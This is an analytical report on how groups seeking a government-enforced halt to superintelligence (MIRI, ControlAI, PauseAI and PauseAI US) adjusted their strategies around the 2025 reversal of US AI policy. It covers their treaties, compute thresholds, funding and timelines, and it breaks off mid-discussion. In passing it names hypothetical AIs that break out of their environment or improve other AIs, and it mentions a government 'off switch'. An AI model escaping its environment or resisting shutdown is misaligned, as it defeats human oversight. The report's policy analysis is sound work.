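# How advocates of halting superintelligence changed strategy after the US executive turned against AI regulation

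## Who the halt advocates are and what they needed from Washington

Several advocacy organisations want governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to control such a system and that building one could cause human extinction. Some ask for a pause, others for a ban or a prohibition. This report uses "halt" for all three, meaning a stop that governments enforce, because a promise by companies to slow down would not satisfy any of these groups.

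Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a halt would eventually need the US government's cooperation. In January 2025 Donald Trump returned to the presidency, revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day, and within the week made American dominance in AI official policy. Halt advocates have since tried to influence the UK Parliament, Congress, the US states, other countries and public opinion, although some of that work had begun earlier. Judging whether this was a sound response or a way of not facing the failure of the original plan first requires knowing what that plan was and how much Washington had ever helped it.

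### What each organisation demands

The oldest of the groups is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which spent most of its history on technical research. MIRI wants a treaty. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued publicly for one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Article I bars each party from developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means", or trying to, and requires each to prevent others from doing so within its borders. MIRI's fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Because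 the parties would not trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check what they are used for. Current AI applications would stay available.

Aaron Scher of MIRI argued in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that the treaty has to cover the whole world because superintelligence built in any country would threaten people everywhere. He said the treaty may also have to last, because safety research could take a long time. A plan in which US companies race ahead of China, he argued, might leave only a couple of months for that research.

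ControlAI is younger and more openly political. It is a non-profit company in Britain and, in the United States, a 501(c)(4), a tax status that leaves it free to lobby. Its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), before ControlAI had much of a record. ControlAI advocates a global prohibition on developing superintelligence and declines to support measures that would not reduce the extinction risk, such as moratoriums on data centres.

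ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* defines superintelligence as systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". A law that used this definition would permit a machine far more capable than any single person. The model policy that ControlAI gives legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, sets a much lower threshold and would forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.

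PauseAI, which formed in 2023, is a network of volunteer groups. It had 15 national groups by late 2025, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for people to "globally halt frontier AI development" until they know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Frontier AI is the most capable AI of the day, so this halt would begin now, well short of superintelligence. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed that all UN member states sign a treaty and set up an agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs and deployments. Nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, unless its safety was guaranteed. The halt would be permanent if no one ever found a way to make such systems safe. PauseAI also backs measures that would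 only slow the industry, such as a ban on training with copyrighted material. ControlAI's stricter focus leaves little room for such measures.

PauseAI US is legally separate from the other PauseAIs, according to *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* by Holly Elmore, its founder and executive director (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). It demands "a pause on frontier AI development until it is safe to proceed", and pursues this by building a grassroots movement and lobbying lawmakers. PauseAI has since publicly disendorsed PauseAI US, saying that attacks on people's character conflict with its own commitment to nonviolence (quoted in the discussion under the LessWrong post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*). One organisation's success in Congress is therefore not evidence that the other's strategy works.

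A ban on superintelligence is nominally a much smaller request than a pause on all frontier AI, but the difference narrows in practice because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. To be sure of stopping superintelligence, a government would have to stop or license training runs for less capable models too. Such limits are usually based on the amount of computation in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI all rely on FLOP thresholds.

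### A Narrow Path

The most complete plan from the period before Trump's return is *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), two of them under forum usernames, announced on 7 October 2024. ControlAI wrote it, although it has its own name and website. In the Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI states "we wrote A Narrow Path", and the staff list in ControlAI's *About Us* includes both Miotti and a policy researcher called Tolga Bilge. Agreement between *A Narrow Path* and ControlAI's other publications therefore doesn't show that a second group shares ControlAI's views.

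The plan has three phases. Phase 0, "Safety", calls for countries to adopt laws and institutions at once to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that rivalry between states or a rogue project does not break the arrangement. This phase includes a joint research project called GUARD. Humanity would work out a proper science of intelligence and build transformative AI under human control only in Phase 2, "Flourishing".

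Phase 0 carries most of the weight, and its policies serve four conditions:

- no AIs that improve other AIs;
- no AIs that can break out of their environment;
- no "unbounded" AIs, meaning systems whose behaviour nobody can predict or limit in advance;
- a cap on general intelligence, so that no system reaches a superhuman level across tasks.

The ban on AIs improving AIs applies to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by programmers. The definition is meant to exclude ordinary software, but it covers practically every modern language model, since training is that kind of optimisation. AI companies now use such models to write much of their code, so the ban would heavily restrict how the industry works long before anyone came near superintelligence.

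ControlAI's brief for national governments turns the same conditions into measures a legislature could pass. An independent regulator would issue separate licences for training above 10²⁵ FLOP, for data centres and cloud providers above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and for applications that build on a licensed model. The four prohibitions would apply at any scale. The regulator could withdraw a licence, delete a system or bring criminal proceedings, and a safety board could order a shutdown. Each country would turn its existing AI Safety Institute into the regulator. These institutes are government testing bodies of the kind Britain and the United States set up in 2023.

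*A Narrow Path* gives the United States no special role in its summary. Phase 0 addresses "countries" in general, and in the Direct Institutional Plan ControlAI expects individual nations to legislate first and build pressure for a treaty. This is a sensible approach for a plan meant for many parliaments, but it obscures the plan's dependence on the United States. A licence requirement for training above 10²⁵ FLOP has little effect in a country where nobody trains at that scale. If every G7 member except the United States adopted Phase 0, most of the laboratories that worry ControlAI would carry on as before outside those countries.

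### Why a halt runs through the executive branch

ControlAI has published its theory of change in some detail, setting out the steps by which it expects its work to achieve its goal and the assumption behind each step. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour work backwards from an international ban. They argue that a strong enough coalition of countries has to want a ban, and that the executive branch in each country has to want it because the executive negotiates on urgent security matters. They also argue that executives seldom take bold positions on their own and mostly respond to colleagues, the news media, legislators and voters. ControlAI therefore informs these groups about extinction risk and expects the resulting pressure to reach the executive. The last result it hopes for in the United States is that the government takes steps towards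 negotiating a prohibition.

Miotti and colleagues' plan depends most on the assumption that lack of awareness is the main obstacle to a ban. They reason that almost nobody wants to die, so people who hear the case plainly will tend to support one. But an official could hear the case and not believe it, or believe it and conclude that a rival will build superintelligence anyway. They put the chance of success at about 10% with $50 million a year, and admit that this estimate comes mostly from gut feeling. One condition for success is that the major powers, "including the US and China", decide that a ban serves their interests. Failing that, the coalition must be strong enough to deter those outside it, and they name China as the country that might stay out.

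PauseAI needs Washington for much the same reasons. In its 2024 proposal, it asked individual countries to pause immediately, "especially the US", which is home to virtually all leading AI companies, but conceded that no country could be expected to give up its competitive advantage for long unless others did the same. Its theory of change also includes a route that avoids a treaty. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips for large training runs, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, so a stop at any of the three would stop the industry. But Washington has influence over this route too. Nvidia is an American company, and US export rules reach many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Washington has also pressed the Dutch government for years to restrict what ASML sells to China.

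Halt advocates depended on the US executive because it negotiates treaties, controls chip exports and has jurisdiction over the laboratories. One plan from outside these organisations makes that dependence explicit. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued for preventing the development of superintelligence altogether. In his worked example, the US executive first asks every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. It then urges other countries to follow, and hints that the American pause may end if they refuse. The essay is dated 5 March 2025, six weeks after the executive began dismantling much weaker rules.

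### Whether the executive had ever been an ally

These rules came from Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the most ambitious action any US president had taken on advanced AI. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report to the Department of Commerce when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe how they protected the model, who held its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it had performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well.

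| | What triggers the rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second | The company reports to the government |
| ControlAI, national brief | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP; data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | No work without a licence |
| PauseAI, 2024 proposal | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 10¹² parameters, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4 | No training unless safety is guaranteed |
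| Keep the Future Human, example | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP; running a model above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | The company stops |

The training thresholds differ by at most a factor of a hundred. The cluster thresholds are further apart. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so ControlAI's licence would start at about a hundred chips and Biden's reporting duty at about a hundred thousand. The last column matters more than either threshold, because under Biden's order no official had the power to stop a company that had filed its report from training whatever it liked, regardless of the test results.

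A halt needs that power, a way to verify compliance, and an agreement with China. The order was a modest start on verification, since the government would at least have learned who was training what and where the largest clusters were. The Biden administration held talks with China about AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But US policy mainly aimed to stay ahead. Biden restricted exports of advanced chips to China from October 2022. His national security memorandum of October 2024 made it an aim to lead the world in developing safe AI, and in his last week in office he ordered agencies to offer federal land for giant data centres.

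So Biden was never an ally of a halt, but his administration took catastrophic risk seriously enough to ask questions about it. It also created a reporting threshold and a testing institute, which a later, more frightened government might have turned into a licensing threshold and a regulator. No one knows whether it would have. The Department of Commerce proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but had not made it final when Biden left office.

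### The reversal of 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, along with many other executive actions. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he declared it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance", told officials to review everything done under the old order, and called for an action plan within 180 days.

Vice-President JD Vance told delegates at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The summit was the third in a series that Britain had begun in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety, and PauseAI had hoped that such summits would produce its treaty. The United States declined to sign the summit's mild, non-binding joint statement. ControlAI's plan would have made the US AI Safety Institute the American regulator.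 In June the Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The action plan appeared on 23 July under the title *Winning the Race*. Its first pillar was faster innovation, and it also put pressure on the states by recommending that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. The plan did not propose a halt, but it kept some of the tools that a halt would use. It directed the renamed centre to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks and recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips, which is also on PauseAI's list of ways to police a treaty. The administration wanted location verification to keep the chips away from China, whose cooperation MIRI's treaty requires.

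## What each organisation changed after January 2025 and what it had begun before

The executive's turn against AI regulation can explain why halt advocates moved their effort elsewhere only if they decided to do so after the turn, or after people could see it coming. Trump won the election on 5 November 2024. He had already said he would scrap Biden's AI order on taking office, according to the Benton Institute's *Trump plans to dismantle Biden AI safeguards after victory* (2024), and on 6 November Axios (2024) predicted that AI would now grow up in a "permissive, anything-goes household". Advocates therefore had about eleven weeks' warning before Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

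| Organisation | Decision | When | Election (5 Nov 2024) | Revocation (20 Jan 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Puts policy and communications ahead of research | 2023, announced January 2024 | Before | Before |
| PauseAI | Forms as a volunteer movement | 2023 | Before | Before |
| ControlAI | Campaigns on the Bletchley summit, the EU AI Act and deepfakes | October 2023 to June 2024 | Before | Before |
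| ControlAI | Gives its first briefings on extinction risk to UK parliamentarians | September 2024 | Before | Before |
| ControlAI | Publishes *A Narrow Path* | October 2024 | Before | Before |
| ControlAI | Makes the briefings systematic, with cold outreach | November or December 2024 | About the same time or just after | Before |
| PauseAI US | Keeps its programme of protest and lobbying | Soon after the election | After | Before |
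| ControlAI | Publishes the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP) | March 2025 | After | After |
| ControlAI | Starts regular briefings in Congress and the Canadian Parliament | About mid-2025 | After | After |
| MIRI | Publishes its book and draft treaty | September 2025 | After (book already under way) | After |
| MIRI | Starts a daily news service and calls in the press for a US-led halt | 2026 | After | After |

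Only the last four decisions could be responses to the revocation itself, and the book was in preparation before Trump took office.

### Why MIRI turned from research to governments

MIRI changed direction more sharply than any of the others, and did so while Joe Biden was president. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI had adopted three objectives during 2023. It would work for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain the danger to a broad audience, and continue some research. MIRI (2024) expected the first two to take priority over the third.

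MIRI's technical research had dealt with alignment, the problem of building an AI that is far more capable than people but still does what its makers intend. MIRI began a large, engineering-heavy push in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", and MIRI started to scale its research back. Three years later Bourgon wrote that researchers across the field had made little progress relative to what the problem required, and that most of them were either working on something other than the central difficulty or assuming it away. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence.

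When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. On that forecast, research that might succeed in several decades would come too late.

MIRI turned to governments because of the public reaction to AI in 2023. It had long considered an enforceable worldwide agreement so difficult that even an unlikely technical solution looked like the better bet. In March of that year, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite moratorium on large training runs in *TIME*, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their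 probability of doom, and senators took notes.

Bourgon wrote that the policy efforts in MIRI's new strategy "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI would press them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

This was a large bet on thin evidence. A widely read article and an attentive Senate forum showed that politicians would listen, but not that they would restrain a profitable industry. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's, disagreed with the strategy in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI's advantage lay in research, especially research that could support safety standards, and she expected more from persuading laboratories and scientists than from hoping for substantial regulation within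 one to three years. Nearly three years later, Congress has passed no law that limits the training of frontier models, so her forecast has held up in Washington. It is unclear whether the laboratories would have listened to MIRI.

One reader also objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them from similar intellectual backgrounds, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem would stay unsolved. The reader added that physics had sometimes looked stuck until someone dropped a mistaken assumption. Another reader warned that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment appeared to make progress, even if the progress was illusory. Someone replying from MIRI's side conceded that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. The case for MIRI's change of strategy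 therefore depends on pessimism about a technical problem rather than on who is president.

### What MIRI added in 2025 and 2026

MIRI published a status update at the end of 2024, within weeks of the election, and did not mention the result. It wrote about hiring, a forthcoming book and new papers from its governance team. It also predicted that it would spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025, and it spent about $7.1 million. Spending so close to the forecast suggests that MIRI did not abandon its plans in January, although a budget total does not show whom the staff were trying to persuade.

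In its fundraising appeal of December 2025, almost a year after the revocation, MIRI (2025) described its governance efforts as still "mostly focused on the U.S. federal government". It also listed some work elsewhere: its researchers had joined the working groups on the EU's code of practice for AI in 2024 and 2025, Bourgon had just appeared before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher had been invited to speak to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. MIRI's two largest products of the year, a book for the general public and a draft treaty, carried out the priorities that Bourgon had announced in January 2024.

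MIRI did not know whether the people who had funded its alignment research would keep giving after it moved away from research. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, promised to match the first $1.6 million. The fundraiser brought in $3,402,437, or 57% of the target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Donors gave $1,802,437 of this and the match supplied the rest. Of roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, but the 155 who had given before provided 62% of the donated money, so at least some of MIRI's earlier supporters kept funding it after the change.

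MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Together, the gifts were nearly four times what the fundraiser had raised, and MIRI reported that its reserves had roughly tripled. The fundraiser alone would have covered less than half of the roughly $8 million MIRI expected to spend in 2026. MIRI could therefore grow mainly because of two rich donors, so the money is not a measure of public support for a halt.

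In 2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, which publishes daily news and commentary on subjects including jobs, robots and privacy. MIRI acknowledged that this might surprise people used to hearing it talk about extinction, and said it hoped the wider range would bring in readers who had not thought about that risk. It also continued to urge the US government to lead a global halt, in an opinion piece in *The Hill*, a newspaper that covers Congress. A companion effort collected signs that China might be willing to negotiate.

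### PauseAI US and the second Trump term

PauseAI had no research programme to abandon, since protest and lobbying were its methods from the start.

Soon after the election, someone asked PauseAI US in an online forum what a second Trump administration would mean for it. The questioner expected the administration to emphasise defence, national security and competition with China, and thought this would make it harder to lobby for a pause. PauseAI US replied that its next actions would "remain the same no matter who is in office". It would keep protesting and lobbying for the same proposal, but would adjust its lobbying to whoever now had influence. It also expected its educational work to address different topics and misconceptions.

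PauseAI US also objected to the premise of the question. It criticised what it saw as effective altruists' habit of dropping a cause once it becomes hard and looking for an easier one. Effective altruists try to direct money and effort to wherever they do the most good, and many people who fund or work on AI safety come from that movement. PauseAI US believed its presence in Washington became more important when the government there became more hostile.

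The same questioner worried that public advocacy would make AI a partisan issue. PauseAI US replied that it was bipartisan and that its message was strong because it was simple and matched what people already felt. This reasonably describes its own conduct but does little to address the worry, because one party could still adopt the opposite position even if the group gave both parties the same message.

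PauseAI US considered leaving and publicly refused. The problem with its answer is that if the next steps are the same whoever wins, an election cannot count as evidence about whether those steps will work. The one condition it named for doing something else was that grassroots protest and lobbying became impossible. That sets a very low bar for continuing, because protest can remain possible for years while achieving nothing.

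### ControlAI's campaigns before the Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI formed in October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The main laboratories were promoting "responsible scaling policies", in which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. ControlAI saw these as permission to keep building more powerful systems, and campaigned to stop the summit from endorsing them. The summit's communiqué did not endorse them. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* credits the organisation with this outcome and with a speech in which the prime minister acknowledged the risk of extinction.

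ControlAI next campaigned in Brussels. France, Germany and Italy wanted to exempt foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other companies build products, from binding rules in the EU AI Act, but the final text regulated them. In *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*, ControlAI claims to have defeated the exemption. Members of the European Parliament and many other groups had also opposed the exemption, and ControlAI was about two months old, so it can hardly have been decisive alone.

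From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, audio or video that a reasonable viewer would take for a real person. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that the group drafted bills for Britain and the United States, assembled a coalition mostly of organisations with no interest in AI risk, and won public support from 64 UK legislators. ControlAI also says that a motion in the Scottish Parliament endorsed the campaign on 29 February 2024.

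By the summer of 2024, ControlAI already knew how to draft a bill and gather named legislators behind it. It used the same method in its next campaign, but moved from deepfakes, a present harm, to human extinction. Miotti has since disputed that extinction was a new subject for ControlAI, in reply to a critic who accused its leaders of conflating different issues. He cited his 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for international coordination against extinction risk. The Bletchley campaign supports his account. But deepfakes had been the main campaign for half a year, and moving on from them changed what ControlAI asked legislators to do. ControlAI made this change before the result of the US election was known.

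### When the British briefings began

ControlAI and its allies give several dates for the start of its work on extinction risk in the UK Parliament, and these fall on both sides of the November 2024 US election. Leticia García Martínez, the policy adviser who gave most of the briefings, dates the first ones to September 2024 and adds in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) that they became systematic in November. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) dates the start of cold outreach, or contacting lawmakers without an introduction, to December. It was written by two members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI and shares some of its people.

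These dates can all be right if ControlAI tried a few briefings in September and held more later. In that case, it decided to brief British parliamentarians before the election and expanded the briefings afterwards. Dating the campaign from December also makes it look faster. By its allies' reckoning, ControlAI took sixteen months from December to reach the 125 supporters it had in early May 2026, but it took about twenty if the campaign began in September.

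ControlAI was already known to some in Parliament when its campaign began, so the claim that the campaign started from nothing also needs correcting. A few months earlier, 64 legislators had publicly backed ControlAI on deepfakes. García Martínez writes that it had no insider contacts in Parliament, and lgonza writes that the campaign started with "zero contacts". A signature on another subject does not make someone an insider, and the general election of July 2024 had replaced about half of the House of Commons.

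In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, her first account of the work, García Martínez (2025) recalls that she began by looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI. This was slow and reached few people, so she wrote to all of them instead. That took little effort, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected.

Britain was also a natural place for ControlAI to try this in September 2024, regardless of US politics. The organisation was British, and the Labour Party had just won office after promising binding regulation of the most powerful AI models. ControlAI's statement asked the government to keep that promise.

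### What ControlAI said about the DIP

The Direct Institutional Plan (DIP) is the change most likely to have been a response to Trump, because ControlAI published it in March 2025, after he took office. It asks people to draft policies against superintelligence and to inform everyone relevant in the democratic process about them. ControlAI justified the plan by pointing to its British pilot, in which more than 20 parliamentarians had signed on in under three months.

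ControlAI's companion essay, *Designing the DIP*, explains the choice in more detail. ControlAI wanted a plan that would solve the whole problem if it succeeded, and it criticised organisations that test models for danger but leave others to act on the results. It also wanted to state its beliefs openly, work through democratic institutions, and always have useful work for additional people and money. Its main example of the opposite approach was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded largely by Moskovitz. ControlAI accused the grant-maker of trying to place trusted people in AI companies and in government, including the Department of Commerce under Biden.

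Neither document mentions Trump's election or the revocation. Influence that depends on allies in government posts is fragile, since many of them leave when the president does, and by March 2025 the change of administration was a recent example. Citing it would have strengthened the argument in *Designing the DIP*. Its absence suggests that ControlAI either had worked out its case earlier or preferred not to bring Trump into it.

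In the DIP, ControlAI also announced that it was looking to apply its British approach in the United States. By spring 2026, according to lgonza, it had been briefing members of Congress and their staff for about nine months, and Canadian parliamentarians for about as long. It had also begun work in Germany. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), called the UK a "proof of concept" and planned to expand significantly in the United States and enter every other G7 country. ControlAI says it follows this sequence because legislators in a second country take the subject more seriously when dozens of British ones have already signed, a reason unrelated to the White House.

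### Continuation, expansion and redirection

After January 2025, the organisations mostly continued or expanded what they had already begun. PauseAI US kept protesting and lobbying. MIRI published the kind of work it had hired people to produce, still mainly for an audience in Washington. ControlAI expanded its British campaign and then took it to other countries, including the United States, whose executive had just rejected AI regulation.

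The clearest changes of direction came before January 2025. MIRI left research for policy in 2023 after concluding that research had failed, which brought it closer to Washington. ControlAI moved from deepfakes to extinction risk between June and September 2024. The closest to a change of direction after the revocation is MIRI's decision to write about jobs and privacy as well as extinction. This is almost the reverse of ControlAI's move two years before. MIRI's decision is about how to win an audience, and MIRI has not connected it with the president.

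The executive branch was essential to these groups' plans, but there is also little sign that before 2025 they had a substantial effort aimed at the White House that could be "redirected". Their best-documented work from that period was aimed at other people. MIRI answered requests for comment from government bodies, Bourgon went to a Senate forum, and ControlAI's early campaigns targeted a British summit, the EU and British legislators.

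MIRI and PauseAI US did not retreat from a failed campaign in the White House, but one could reasonably ask why they did not redirect more. Their plan ends with the US executive negotiating a treaty, which became much harder to achieve in January 2025, yet their published strategies hardly changed.

### What dates and documents cannot settle

The revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 did not cause MIRI to change its priorities in 2023. But organisations could have made some later changes because they expected the revocation. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order, and Trump had a good chance of winning. When ControlAI began its briefings that September, its leaders may have seen Britain as a useful hedge against a hostile US government. The timing allows this, but they have not said so in anything they have published.

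Silence about Trump in the later documents is also weak evidence. ControlAI and PauseAI US both want support from Republicans and Democrats, and presenting their strategy as a response to Trump would put off half of the people they need. MIRI also wants support from both parties, and as a 501(c)(3) charity it may not campaign for or against candidates. An organisation could have changed its plans because of Trump's election and still had good reasons not to mention him.

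Internal budgets and planning papers from late 2024 would be better evidence, especially if they showed cancelled work on the US executive. Without them, the growth of ControlAI's British campaign in November and December 2024 is the hardest change to explain, because it came within weeks of the US election but also after a successful trial. If Kamala Harris had won, ControlAI might have sent its next staff member to Washington instead of writing to more peers, or it might have expanded the British campaign anyway.

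## How to tell a sound change of route from the avoidance of failure

An organisation that loses access to one government and turns to others may have adapted sensibly, or it may be avoiding failure by changing its activities so that it never has to test its theory of change or admit that the theory has failed. Outsiders can check whether the new activities could still lead to a halt, and whether the organisation would find out if they could not. They can seldom settle the question by looking at motives, because they cannot see internal documents.

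### The steps from awareness to enforcement

ControlAI and PauseAI expect a halt to come about in much the same way. People learn of the risk, officials take a position, governments legislate, the major powers agree, and somebody enforces the agreement. In ControlAI's impact report (2026), a "critical mass of countries" would take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war, ban it at home, and enforce the ban abroad with the inspections and sanctions that states already use against nuclear proliferation. PauseAI expects a small group of countries to start a treaty, perhaps at a summit, and others to join later. Its precedents are the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

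| Step | Who has to act | Need for the US executive |
|---|---|---|
| People learn of the risk | Voters, journalists, legislators | None |
| Officials take a position | Legislators first, then ministers | None at the start, but its own officials must eventually do so |
| Governments legislate | Parliaments, Congress, US states | None abroad; in Washington the president can veto, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers |
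| Major powers agree | Heads of government, diplomats | Essential, because the president negotiates for the United States |
| Someone enforces the agreement | Regulators, inspectors, export-control agencies | Essential for laboratories on American soil, unless other countries can compel the United States |

The US executive can do little to stop the early steps but a great deal to stop the late ones. This matters because a halt requires every step to succeed, so its chance is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step given that the earlier ones have happened. If, for illustration, each of the first three steps has a 50% chance and the last two together have a 10% chance, the whole plan has a 1.25% chance. If campaigners made the first three steps certain, the plan's chance would rise eightfold, but only to 10%, so it would still probably fail.

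ControlAI would reply that the late steps depend on the early ones, since Miotti and colleagues expect outside pressure to move the executive. If they are right, work to raise awareness also makes an agreement more likely, and we should see ministers start to behave differently where many legislators have come to support a ban.

PauseAI sees a different weak point, the lack of pressure from voters. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing from ControlAI and believes it, but does nothing because no voter has ever raised the subject with her. If they are right about her, an organisation could convince hundreds of politicians without getting any of them to act. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a pause and think their movement can supply three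 of them.

ControlAI objects to organisations that test AI models and leave others to act on the results, because nobody is then responsible for the hardest part of the work. That objection is also a good standard for judging plans to win a halt, and it would apply to a campaign that tried to persuade only legislators and left persuading the president to someone else.

### How blocked causes have succeeded elsewhere

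*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, explains why a policy can stay fixed for decades and then change quickly. A small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups controls the subject and shares a favourable view of it. Challengers who cannot break into the circle look for another institution with the authority to decide, such as a court or a different committee, where they expect a friendlier audience. Political scientists call this venue shopping.

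Nuclear power in the United States is Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case. *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems* recounts that the policy circle centered on the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors. Opponents got little from the commission, so they went to the courts and the states. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the commission to properly consider environmental damage when it licensed reactors. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and moved regulation to a separate agency. Two years later California barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste, and the Supreme Court let the law stand. After 1978, US utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years.

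The opponents succeeded partly because the new venues had legal power over reactors. A court could give the commission orders, and a state could refuse to allow construction. The public had also come to see reactors as dangerous rather than modern. The campaign deserves only part of the credit, because the industry was already struggling with rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand than utilities had forecast. A state legislature that regulates an AI company within its borders would be a fairly close parallel, but the British Parliament is a poor one because it has no jurisdiction over a training run in Texas.

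Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists beyond Borders* (1998) describes influence from abroad as a "boomerang pattern". E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises the pattern this way: activists blocked by their own government ask international organisations for help. Those organisations then rally foreign governments or international bodies to put pressure on that government.

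Argentina after the military coup of 1976 is one of Keck and Sikkink's main examples. The junta abducted and killed thousands of people, and the courts gave their relatives almost no help. Argentine groups passed testimony to Amnesty International, which sent a mission that year and published its findings in 1977. The Carter administration cut military aid, and in 1978 it held up export credit for a hydroelectric project that the junta wanted. The junta then agreed to admit the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which came in September 1979. Disappearances had fallen steeply by then. But the junta had also largely destroyed the guerrilla groups, which gave it less reason to keep abducting people. Foreign pressure therefore probably explains only part of the fall.

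Keck and Sikkink thought such campaigns worked best when there were identifiable victims, when people could easily see who had harmed them, and when the target government needed something from outside. Argentina's junta needed credit and cared about its reputation. Halt advocates have no identifiable victims, because human extinction is a prediction. They also need to put pressure on the United States, which was the country applying it in Argentina's case. Fournes wants every other government to "put pressure on the US government to get on board". Amadori, writing for ControlAI, recommends that middle powers (states other than the United States and China with enough weight to matter together) bind themselves by treaty to prevent superintelligence. Either proposal works only if those countries can withhold something that Washington wants.

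A campaign that begins abroad also has more difficulty showing whom it represents. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) points out that people usually see boomerang campaigns as speaking for, and answerable to, the local activists who asked for help. It also describes campaigns that run the other way, in which international organisations meet an obstacle internationally and recruit local actors to get round it. A British organisation that lobbies in Ottawa to influence Washington is closer to the second kind, so an American official could fairly ask which Americans it represents.

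### Why people persist with plans that are failing

Venue shopping and the boomerang can be good reasons for an organisation to change route after a defeat, but psychologists have also studied worse reasons for carrying on. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive who allocates research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division to fund, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well and others that it had done badly, and gave them all more money to distribute. Students gave the most to the chosen division when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly.

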